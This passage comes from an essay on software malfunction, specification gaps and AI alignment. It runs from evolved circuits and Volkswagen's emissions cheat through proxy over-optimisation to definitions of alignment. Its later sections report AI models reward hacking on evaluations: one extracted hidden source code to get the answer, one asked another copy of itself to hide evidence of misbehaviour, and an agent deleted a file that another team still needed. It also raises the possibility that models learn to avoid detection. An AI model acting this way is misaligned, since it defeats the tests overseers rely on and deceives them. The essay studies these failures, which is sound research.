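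2. All copies of a piece of software contain the same instructions.
3. Copies with the same instructions can perform differently only if the hardware running them fails.
4. When hardware fails, the hardware is at fault and not the software.
5. So no copy can fall short of its type because of the software, which means that software cannot dysfunction.
6. If every copy fails to do what people wanted, somebody made a mistake in the design, and the designer is responsible.

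They illustrate this with a program that was meant to multiply two numbers but adds them because somebody wrote it wrongly. They say that, strictly speaking, a copy of this program should be judged as an adding program, and that it works as one. If a compiler translates a correct program wrongly, the compiler is at fault. But a compiler is also software, so the same argument applies to it.

"Design" here includes the text of the program. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign, Floridi and colleagues call this a design error, although the program also departs from its specification. They accept that software can fail to meet its specification, but they attribute the failure to a mistake in the design. Fresco and Primiero (2013) had already argued in *Miscomputation* that malfunction is only one of several ways a computation can go wrong.

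The multiplication example is still hard to accept, because a program judged only by what it actually does can never malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports the same objection to causal-role theories, which identify a device's function with its actual physical capacities. On these theories, a kettle that cannot boil water does not have the function of boiling water, so its failure to boil water does not make it broken.

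The conclusion also depends on how narrowly one defines the type. Floridi and colleagues accept that software can misfunction in a loose sense, judged by comparing one product with another. In their invented example, Microsoft Word restarts whenever a user types in English, then switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while a rival word processor doesn't. They compare the two as members of a wider type. But a program that adds when it was meant to multiply also belongs to a wider type, programs meant for multiplying, and is much less effective than the others. They concede that a camera model that took no pictures might count as dysfunctional compared with cameras in general, and it is unclear why software should be different.

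### Complete control

The philosophers de Haas and Houkes (2025) reply in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that the argument rests on two assumptions. The first, "complete control", is that software engineers fully determine what a machine does. The second, "self-containedness", is that software is a single unit through which they do it. De Haas and Houkes reject both because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and because many people and programs now take part in creating and running it. A device can therefore perform worse than expected even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error.

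Some Xerox scanners replaced one digit with another for eight years, at settings that Xerox believed were safe, so Xerox did not have complete control of them. That lack of control does not show that the bug was anything other than a mistake in the program. Every affected machine had the bug, as step 6 describes. The lack of control matters more to whether Xerox deserves blame, but it is only a partial excuse, because Kriesel exposed the fault by scanning a printed page of small numbers.

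Self-containedness looks more promising at first. Two offices could own the same model with the same software and get different results because someone in one office had chosen the "normal" setting. No hardware had failed, so step 3 seems false. But Floridi and colleagues could answer that the setting is an input, like the page on the glass, and that two identical copies should do the same thing only when they receive the same inputs.

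One of Floridi and colleagues' own examples further supports de Haas and Houkes. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file Windows needed to start, and several thousand players' computers would not start. Floridi and colleagues count this as a design error in every copy of the game. But the file name would have been harmless on an operating system that did not use it, so the damage depended partly on software the game's makers had not written.

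They should probably have recognised such a well-known name. It is harder to say this of developers whose program relies on dozens of components from different suppliers, each of which works as documented and goes wrong only in combination with the rest. De Haas and Houkes say that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it. Their reply refutes the claim that every software failure is due to either hardware or a design error, but it doesn't apply to the scanner bug, which was an ordinary mistake.

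The two sides' arguments also don't settle how to describe what happened at "normal" quality, where Xerox knew that digits might change. If the scanner's function is to store an accurate picture of the page, it did its job badly, but if its function is to make a small file, it did its job with a harmful side effect. Xerox could have avoided the side effect by having the scanner store the differences between similar characters, so on the second description the whole model misfunctioned. The choice between the descriptions depends on whether Xerox or the person scanning the page determines what the scanner is for.

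### From peace to four volts

Smith, who used the false alarm at Thule to argue that proofs cannot establish that a program does what people intend, also asked whose intention that would be. He imagined a chain of people, each of whom interprets what the previous one wants:

1. The people want peace.
2. The president thinks that means a strong defence.
3. The defence department thinks that means nuclear weapons systems.
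4. The weapons designers ask for control systems to monitor radar signals.
5. The computer companies have to respond to six particular radar patterns.
6. The engineers have to build signal amplifiers with certain circuit characteristics.
7. A technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a particular wire.

Smith also suggests another candidate, which is what people looking back twenty years later would say somebody should have intended.

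A program could distinguish two volts from four without error while the station reported that the moon was a missile attack. Smith compares this with the ways a hospital can fail. If the beams collapse, the company that supplied them is at fault. If the beams hold but the operating room door is too narrow for a bed, people will blame the architects. If the building is perfect but stands in a forest where no patient can reach it, they will blame the planners.

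The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly describes computing systems as a series of levels, from the intentions of customers and users, through the specification and the program, to the running machine. Each level is the standard for the one below it. On this view, the question "Did it malfunction?" is incomplete until somebody says which level is the standard, just as Burgess's relation is incomplete until somebody names the program.

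This makes Smith's question more precise but doesn't answer it. The higher intentions arguably take priority, because the lower ones matter only if they serve the higher ones. Nobody would want a program that distinguishes two volts from four if it didn't help with anything else. But the higher intentions are a poor standard for judging a single part. Nobody can test an amplifier by checking whether there is peace, and a president's mistake about how to keep the peace is not a fault in the amplifier.

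### The coin machine in Panama

Many philosophers would say that the designer's intention decides whether a device has malfunctioned. *Functions From Regulation* states this view using a stapler. Somebody set out to make something that staples sheets of paper together, so that is its function, and a loaded stapler that will not staple is defective. This is plausible for a stapler on a desk, but less plausible once a device belongs to someone who wants to use it for something else.

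Daniel Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) gives the example of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and it releases a drink. If a metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into the same state, the machine has made a mistake. Somebody then moves the machine to Panama, where its new owners install it because it accepts the quarter-balboa, a coin so similar to a quarter that the machine cannot tell them apart.

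Nothing inside the machine has changed, but in Panama an American quarter is the wrong coin, and accepting one is the mistake. If the original designers' intention still decided what counted as an error, the machine would err every time a customer bought a drink with the local money. Dennett concludes that the machine's state means whatever its current job makes it mean, and that no further fact about the machine could show what it really means. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (2013) argues that Dennett's "design stance", in which people predict what a thing will do from what it is designed to do, combines two ways of describing an object, one that refers to what a designer intended and one that refers only to a purpose.

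A theory based only on use has the opposite problem, because people use things for many purposes. Floridi and colleagues mention a telephone used as a doorstop. If the door swings shut, nobody would say the telephone had malfunctioned.

Wybo Houkes, who co-wrote the reply about software, and Pieter Vermaas developed a theory between the two. They say that designers mainly produce use plans. *Developing plans of use* defines a plan as an ordering of considered actions that serve as means to a goal. For a kettle, the plan is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. Their book *Technical Functions* (2010) defines a device's function as, roughly, the capacity that helps such a plan succeed. Somebody must have developed the plan with that capacity in mind and passed it on to others, and there must be good reasons to think that the plan will work.

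The owners of the drinks machine in Panama meet these conditions, because they chose the machine for what it could do with local coins and their customers know what to put in the slot. The person with the telephone doesn't meet them, having only improvised. Under this theory, later users can give a device a new function only if they do part of a designer's work.

It also helps with a harder case from the same country. The physicists at the National Oncology Institute who entered several shielding blocks as one ring had created a new use plan for the planning software. They shared the plan with each other but did not test it before treating patients, so they lacked good reasons to rely on it. The software's makers had their own plan but did not properly pass it on, because their manual did not explain how to trace the blocks. On this theory, both the physicists and the software's makers did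 a designer's job badly.

De Haas has since defended the older view for software. In a 2026 paper listed on PhilPeople's *Jeroen de Haas* page, he argues that a program's function can still reflect the effect its designer intended it to have on its surroundings.

### Volkswagen's two modes

All of these theories assume that designers tell users what a device is for. In a September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. The agency said the software did this using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during a test but less well on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form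 smog. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. According to the statement of facts in its plea agreement, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American limits and attract enough customers, so they had engineers write the software instead.

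If the designers' intention decides, Volkswagen's software worked, because the people responsible for it wanted the cars to pass the tests and run differently on the road. The cars had no specification gap either, because they did what the people who commissioned and designed them wanted. The gap was between what Volkswagen wanted and what it told everyone else, including the buyers and regulators, who had neither commissioned nor designed the cars.

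The theory of use plans leads to a better conclusion about the cars. Volkswagen advertised them as clean diesels, so the plan it passed on to buyers was to drive the car normally and stay within the law. Judged by that plan, the emission controls did not work. The company's other plan could succeed only if outsiders didn't learn of it, so it can't have determined the cars' function for the public.

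But this relies on what buyers were told, and some of them may not have cared about nitrogen oxides. They wanted a lively, economical car and got one. Much of the harm fell on people who breathed the exhaust and had no plan for the car. Regulators have to set the standard for emissions, because the law gives them authority over emissions whatever the maker and the driver want. To explain why the software behaved as it did, we still need to examine what the engineers intended.

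Volkswagen's diesel cars misfunctioned by Floridi and colleagues' formal definition, because their exhaust gave people a reason not to use them and was avoidable. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the limit and another up to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. Floridi and colleagues' informal definition fits less well, because it requires the side effect to be unintended, and Volkswagen's engineers knew about theirs.

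The plea agreement also describes a fault in the cheating software. Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some customers' cars. Supervisors suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more strain on the parts than they could withstand for long. The engineers treated this as a malfunction and made the software better at recognising a test by having it check the steering wheel angle. If the supervisors were right about the cause, the cars that Volkswagen considered faulty were the ones whose emission controls were working as regulators required.

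## What changes when a search process produces the design?

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests. When a computer searches for a design, the result can also depend on the conditions of its test, without anyone planning it. The search produces candidate designs and scores each one. The people who run the search choose the scoring method, which serves as the specification.

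### Two evolved circuits

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search that designed a circuit on a real, reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. He gave the search 100 logic cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones vary.

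A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The search worked like this:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage over each burst.
3. It gave each circuit a score based on the difference between its outputs for the two tones.
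4. It copied the best string into the next generation unchanged, and made the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, favouring those with higher scores.
5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The exact scoring rule was

score = | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) | ÷ 10

The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal. Thompson needed them because a circuit that simply connected the input to the output gave slightly different readings for the two tones. Without the constants, the search got stuck on these useless circuits.

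The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect apart from occasional spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of those had no connection that could affect the output. The output of one was not connected to anything, but holding that cell constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

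The chip's makers intended the transistors in each cell to be fully on or fully off, so that engineers could treat the cells as logic. The search received only scores and no information about that intention. The final circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range that occurred during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent.

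Thompson wanted to see what a search could do without the usual rules of design, so this was hardly a failure. But anyone who ordered a tone detector would expect it to work in a warm room and on the next chip from the factory, and the score measured neither. In Jackson's terms, the circuit depended on environment assumptions that nobody had written down. It would have been hard to write them down afterwards, because Thompson could only guess at how some of the cells worked. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

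Some circuits in a later experiment scored well without doing the job at all. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio*, describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular alternating signal. It was to run at 25 kilohertz, using ten transistors joined by programmable switches and no capacitors. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded a strong output as well, even if it was only noise:

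score = a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (f_target − | f_target − f |)

Here a is the strength of the output and f its average frequency, over 20 samples taken in two milliseconds. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency rewards a steady signal, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. The constant k sets the weight of frequency relative to strength. When the frequency was 60 hertz or below, only strength counted, because Layzell did not want to mistake the 50-hertz hum of the British mains for an oscillation.

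Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak output with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. A circuit could get a good score by outputting a signal of the right frequency, even if it didn't generate that signal itself. Layzell had guarded against stray signals from the mains, but apparently had not thought of the computers.

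Even some of the real oscillators had odd requirements. A few stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell present the radio as an achievement because the search produced a sensor that nobody designed. They argue that a simulation could not have done this, since its programmer would have had to include the radio waves. A simulated search would therefore have prevented this exploit, but it might not have produced a working oscillator. When they simulated one of the successful circuits, with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated version did not oscillate.

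Human designers usually use common sense to fill in what a specification omits, as Smith's refrigerator buyer expects the supplier to do. An engineer asked for an oscillator would not deliver a radio, even if the contract failed to rule one out. A search has only the score, so it may exploit an omission whenever that is easier than doing the job. No programmer asked to sort a list would write a program that returns an empty one, but a search for the shortest program that meets the faulty sorting specification might well find that program first.

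The contrast between human design and search has exceptions on both sides. The builders of Hadrian's Wall put gates above sheer drops, and Volkswagen's engineers exploited a test on purpose. Half of Layzell's search runs produced what he wanted. How often a search ends in a loophole depends on how easy loopholes are to reach and how well they score, because the search has no built-in bias toward them.

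### Pushing an incomplete score too far

An incomplete score may be harmless at first but do great harm later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this must happen. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and the true value U rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint, such as limited money or attention, limits how high the attributes can all be at once, and each attribute has a minimum level. The machine's proxy counts only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the machine keeps raising the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

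Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the machine's objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the floor is. The second theorem supposes that, for every amount u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes its state either impossible or undesirable. Then for any u, however low, optimising any such proxy eventually brings the true value down to u or below, provided that an uncounted attribute has a low enough floor. The converse also holds, so without compactness the guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

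For example, a help desk might have up to ten units of effort to divide between answering quickly (a) and answering correctly (b). The true value is ln a + ln b, but the proxy counts only a. At first the desk uses only six units.

| Speed, a (the proxy) | Accuracy, b | True value, ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

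The first step uses idle effort, so accuracy doesn't suffer and the true value doubles. After that, every gain in speed comes out of accuracy. The proxy rises only from 5 to 9.9 while the true value falls from 3.22 to about −0.01, and it keeps falling without limit as b approaches zero. Somebody who watched only the first step would conclude that the proxy was a good one. (Logarithms have no value at zero, so strictly the theorem applies here if ln a and ln b are the attributes.)

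Several assumptions carry this result, and changing any of them can remove the disaster:

- Accuracy can fall almost to zero. If some rule kept b at 1 or above, the worst outcome would be 2.20, which is still better than the start.
- Speed cannot make up for lost accuracy. If the true value were simply a + b, moving effort from one to the other would cost nothing, and the desk would end at 10 after starting at 6.
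- The machine pushes the proxy all the way. If it stopped at a = 5, it would stop at the best possible point.
- Nobody changes the score along the way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more general sufficient condition for compactness. Roughly, as an attribute increases, the value gained per unit of resources must shrink toward zero, and the attributes must contribute separately to both value and cost. This is often plausible, since people care less about more speed once they have plenty. It is less plausible that every neglected attribute can fall indefinitely, because customers complain and laws set minimum standards.

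They also examine two remedies. The first is to make the machine leave the uncounted attributes as they are, which lets it raise a only to 5. This works in the example because somebody has named b, but in practice the neglected attributes are the ones nobody thought to list. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. The help desk's owner would reward speed until a reached 5, and would then notice that accuracy mattered just as much. This works only if the machine does not waste resources, move faster than people can react, or stop them from changing the proxy.

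In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (March 2026), Wang and Huang consider an agent that gives part of its weight to the score and the rest to what people really want. The agent has limited effort, extra effort brings diminishing returns, and the evaluation measures only some of the qualities that matter. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, and that the total value falls short of the best possible.

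Their result is more general than the earlier theorem but much milder, because it implies only a shortfall, not a collapse. If the help desk's software weighted the speed score and the true value equally, it would settle at a = 6.67 and b = 3.33, and the true value would be 3.10, slightly below the maximum of 3.22. If it put 99 percent of the weight on the score, b would fall to about 0.1 and the true value to about −0.02. So some weight on the true value prevents most of the damage here, but 1 percent is not enough. Wang and Huang note that the model does not apply if only one quality matters, if the evaluation covers them all, or if the agent does not respond to evaluation.

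They also claim that the problem grows without bound as an agent gets more tools, because the possible interactions between tools multiply faster than anyone can test them. They prove that the tested share of these interactions shrinks towards zero if testing budgets grow too slowly. But their further claim that less coverage always means more distortion does not follow from their first result. If only one quality in a hundred were measured, with the same half-and-half weights, each unmeasured quality would still get 99 percent of its ideal effort, because there would be so little measured work to divert effort towards. They also suggest that very capable agents will start to undermine the evaluation itself, but they call this a conjecture.

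### Learning the wrong thing from the right score

Training an AI system is also a search. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions, a program scores the results, and the training process adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely. Even if the score measures exactly what the designers want, the system may learn something else that happened to earn the same score in training.

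*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated world that gained points for each coloured sphere it visited in the correct order and lost points for each wrong visit. During training, the world often contained an expert that visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that took a wrong order. The agent followed that one too. It kept losing points, although it could observe its own score, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

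They call this goal misgeneralisation. A system misgeneralises its goal if it could do the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different goal that also fitted its behaviour in training. "Goal" here describes what the system does, and does not imply that it wants anything. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as an ordinary loss of ability. The sphere-follower was worse because it still navigated well.

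*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a simpler case, in which an agent earned a reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, collecting the coin was closely correlated with reaching the end of the level. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, and kept going there when the coin was elsewhere.

For example, Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten dialogues in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values before working out a sum. When it was then asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher first asked what 6 was.

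These failures don't fit neatly into the categories of ordinary engineering. If the specification is "visit the spheres in the correct order", the trained agent violated it, so the failure is an implementation error, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. If the specification is the set of scored examples the agent met in training, the agent satisfied it, and the specification was incomplete. Shah and colleagues take the first view and say that the feedback was correct but underspecified the goal.

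Even experts with access to the details can find it hard to tell whether a model was scored wrongly in training or learned the wrong lesson from correct scores. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with a harmful one. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, and the training would then have rewarded the wrong thing.

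One remedy is to vary the training conditions more, much as Thompson planned to do by using ten chips. In another experiment, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps also experienced worlds without monsters, and they switched to apples. More varied training helps when engineers know what to vary, but they face the same difficulty as the testers of the delivery robot, who could simulate only the conditions on their list. Shah and colleagues also concede that they built many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples aren't evidence of how common it is.

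### Trained models and their tests

There is much more evidence on how often trained models exploit their scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, describes a harmless case at OpenAI. The company used one model to score the writing of models in training. The scoring model gave higher marks to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models in training learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained new models on some of that text, and they also picked up the habit.

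Other cases undermine the tests that developers rely on. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes cheating by OpenAI's model o3. On one set of research tasks, evaluators first looked for suspiciously high scores. When they then read every run of the affected tasks, they found far more cheating, because many attempts had failed and so had not produced high scores.

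A year later, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR measured the length of a software task by the time a person would need to complete it, and was trying to estimate the length at which the model would succeed half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with enormous uncertainty. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

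Unlike Layzell's search, a language model can be told to respect what the designer meant, but such instructions have not reliably helped. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, such as test data that nearly duplicated the training data. Judges decided that 57.1 percent of final solutions exploited a shortcut. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. MIRI reports a comparison in which cheating rose from 80 to 95 percent when a model was asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

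These rates describe particular tests, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against pooling them. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as exploiting a test. In one group of *BAITBENCH* tasks, agents often read the test answers and used them to choose between candidate solutions. The judges were told to count this only if the submitted solution itself used the leaked answers, and the recorded rate for that group was only 16.3 percent. The survey also cites a comparison of two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model without extra reinforcement learning exploited a test in 0.6 percent of cases, and the model with it did so in 13.9 percent. This suggests that the extra training contributes to the behavior, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on one test.

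Models also differ widely on the same test. The safety company Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 ordinary work scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 8.0 percent for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. As in the help desk example, the agent increased the quantity named in the request but harmed something the request left out.

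The low scores show that training does not inevitably produce frequent cheating, at least on tests like these. They are good news if the models have learned to do the work properly. But METR had noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test it was in, and OpenAI had reported that the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, and wrote that it might worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that ruling this out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in an ordinary test before release.

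## Does the AI notion of alignment add anything?

METR worried that future models might behave well in tests only because they had learned to avoid detection. AI researchers would call such a model misaligned. Many would also call OpenAI's models that kept mentioning goblins misaligned, although engineers could already describe that failure by saying that the scoring model was a poor proxy for good writing. Whether "alignment" adds anything to the engineers' vocabulary depends on which of its several meanings people are using.

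### Four definitions

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave an early warning that AI researchers still quote. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was about machines that learn. A draughts program could by then beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener expected designers to lose track of how such machines reached their decisions, and some machines to act too fast for anyone to correct them. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner might go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he could not sell, before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier.

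Wiener wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better check that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". He was describing a specification gap, and also explaining why a gap can do more harm in a fast machine. People normally deal with gaps by watching a device and correcting it, which is harder when the device acts quickly.

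Most researchers now use "alignment" in a broader sense. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, gives the standard definition, which is that AI systems should pursue goals or encode values that in some sense match human values and interests. Yoav Hollander's post for Foretellix adds reliability. In his version, an aligned system does what the people it acts for intend in all the situations where they use it, and respects the limits they set.

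"Human values" can mean several things. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) repeats a distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. If a smoker who is trying to quit tells a shopping assistant to order cigarettes, the instruction conflicts with the smoker's interests, and we can't tell from the word "aligned" which the assistant should follow.

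In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods of training AI from human feedback, proposed a much narrower meaning. He called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, which he later named "intent alignment". In his example, an assistant who buys apples, thinking the operator likes them, is aligned but mistaken if the operator prefers oranges.

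In the example, "the assistant is trying to do what the operator wants" has two readings. On the *de re* reading, the operator wants the particular thing the assistant is trying to do, which is false because the assistant is trying to buy apples and the operator doesn't want apples. On the *de dicto* reading, the assistant's aim is to do whatever the operator wants, which is true. Christiano chooses the *de dicto* reading, so under his definition, teaching the assistant more about fruit or about the operator makes it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

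Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, defines the alignment problem by the circumstances in which it arises. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) starts with an example involving people. A customer who orders groceries online wants fresh food, but the grocer who picks it may want to get rid of food close to its expiry date, and the customer cannot see what he does. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (the customer) delegates a task to the agent (the grocer).

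*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the idea to AI. When a person delegates a task to an AI system, an alignment problem can arise because the system's objective is a faulty proxy for what the person wants, because one side lacks information the other has, or because several people have a stake in the task and want different things. In LaCroix's main example, police want software to help reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which reflect where officers have been more than where crimes happen. The software therefore sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests.

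### The definitions applied to devices

The table applies these definitions to devices from earlier cases. The entries are interpretations, because Wiener, Christiano and LaCroix were not writing about fire alarms or scanners. The evolved circuit is Layzell's radio, which scored well as an oscillator by amplifying signals from nearby computers.

| Device | Wiener | Broad sense | Christiano | LaCroix |
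|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting alarm | Misaligned: detects low pressure, not lack of water | Misaligned | Does not apply | Misaligned: faulty proxy |
| Warsaw A320 | Misaligned: detects load and wheel speed, not landing | Misaligned | Does not apply | Misaligned: faulty proxy, unclear manual |
| Xerox scanner at "normal" | Depends on whose purpose counts | Misaligned | Does not apply | Misaligned for the office worker, not for Xerox |
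| Xerox scanner at "higher" | Not misaligned: a programming bug | Misaligned | Does not apply | Misaligned: customers could not see the fault |
| Evolved radio | Misaligned: score rewarded a signal from any source | Misaligned | Does not apply | Misaligned: faulty proxy |

Wiener's definition separates the cases much as engineers would. Xerox wanted accurate numbers at the "higher" setting and had specified them, so the machine's purpose was right, but a bug made the program depart from the specification. The A320 also fits the other part of Wiener's warning, because the crew could not override the system when it kept the spoilers closed.

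The broad sense counts every device as misaligned, at least if people judge by results. Großmann warns against judging this way because people can nearly always say after an accident that the outcome was unintended, so "misalignment" becomes a name for any failure. He imagines an AI system that in 2000 invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If transformers later did great harm, people judging by results would have to call the system misaligned, even though it had done what everybody wanted at the time. He recommends settling the intention in advance and judging the system against that. Lawyers judge negligence similarly, by asking what someone could have known when they acted.

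Großmann's remedy brings the broad sense of alignment close to ordinary requirements engineering, in which people write down what they want and then check whether they got it. Both can fail when people leave out something important, as happened at Thule, where nobody had written down anything about the moon.

Christiano's definition doesn't apply to any of these devices. He acknowledged that it is hard to talk about alignment when an assistant can't recognise its operator or communicate with them. It would be pointless to ask whether the scanner that changed a 6 to an 8 had been trying to keep the 6. His definition is the most likely of the four to add something, because it concerns a property that ordinary devices don't have.

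### Is alignment just a requirement?

Khlaaf argues that "value alignment" is a new name for part of requirements engineering. A system requirement is a statement of what a system should do to satisfy people's intentions and needs. Intentions and needs are subjective human values, so a demand that an AI match human values is one kind of system requirement. Wiener's bottle factory supports this. Its owner needed a rule to stop production when nobody was buying, and any competent analyst could have written one without a theory of alignment.

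Khlaaf's more important complaint is that AI developers treat a system that meets its intent as a safe one. In system safety, engineers also ask what harm the system could do *because* it meets its intent. She illustrates this with two requirements for an automated car:

- System requirement: the car must get into the right lane for its next turn.
- Safety requirement: the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

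The passenger cares about the turn, while the safety requirement protects everyone else. Volkswagen's diesels did what the company wanted but harmed people who breathed the exhaust. An AI system perfectly aligned, in Christiano's sense, with a fraudster would commit fraud.

Khlaaf is right about this, and Christiano's definition is consistent with it. Her objection is weaker against the broad sense of alignment, because human values presumably include not injuring strangers. She answers that systems built with good intentions can still cause harm that nobody has explored, so developers still need a separate risk assessment. The delivery robot that blocked a wheelchair user is a good example, since its makers surely didn't want it to do that.

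It is harder to accept that alignment *is* a requirement, because a requirement is a statement and alignment is a property of a system. Khlaaf could reply that engineers need only write the statement down: "The system must try to do what its operator wants." But Jackson and Zave could turn their requirement, "nobody enters without paying", into rules about coins, pushes and locks, all of which the turnstile could detect or control. Nobody can do the same for "try", because trying isn't an event at a machine's inputs or outputs.

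Alignment also requires the machine to work out what its operator wants while it is running, a job engineers normally do before they build anything. According to Christiano, an aligned AI deciding whether to ask if the operator prefers apples or oranges would weigh how much the choice mattered, how sure it already was and how annoying the question would be. By contrast, Suchman's copier could only fit the user's actions into a plan its designers had supplied.

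Analysts would still have to look for losses and hazards, because an operator may want something dangerous or forget to mention a bystander. But if the system tried to do what its operator wanted, a gap in its instructions would do less damage than the same gap in a scanner's specification.

### Contracts and delegation

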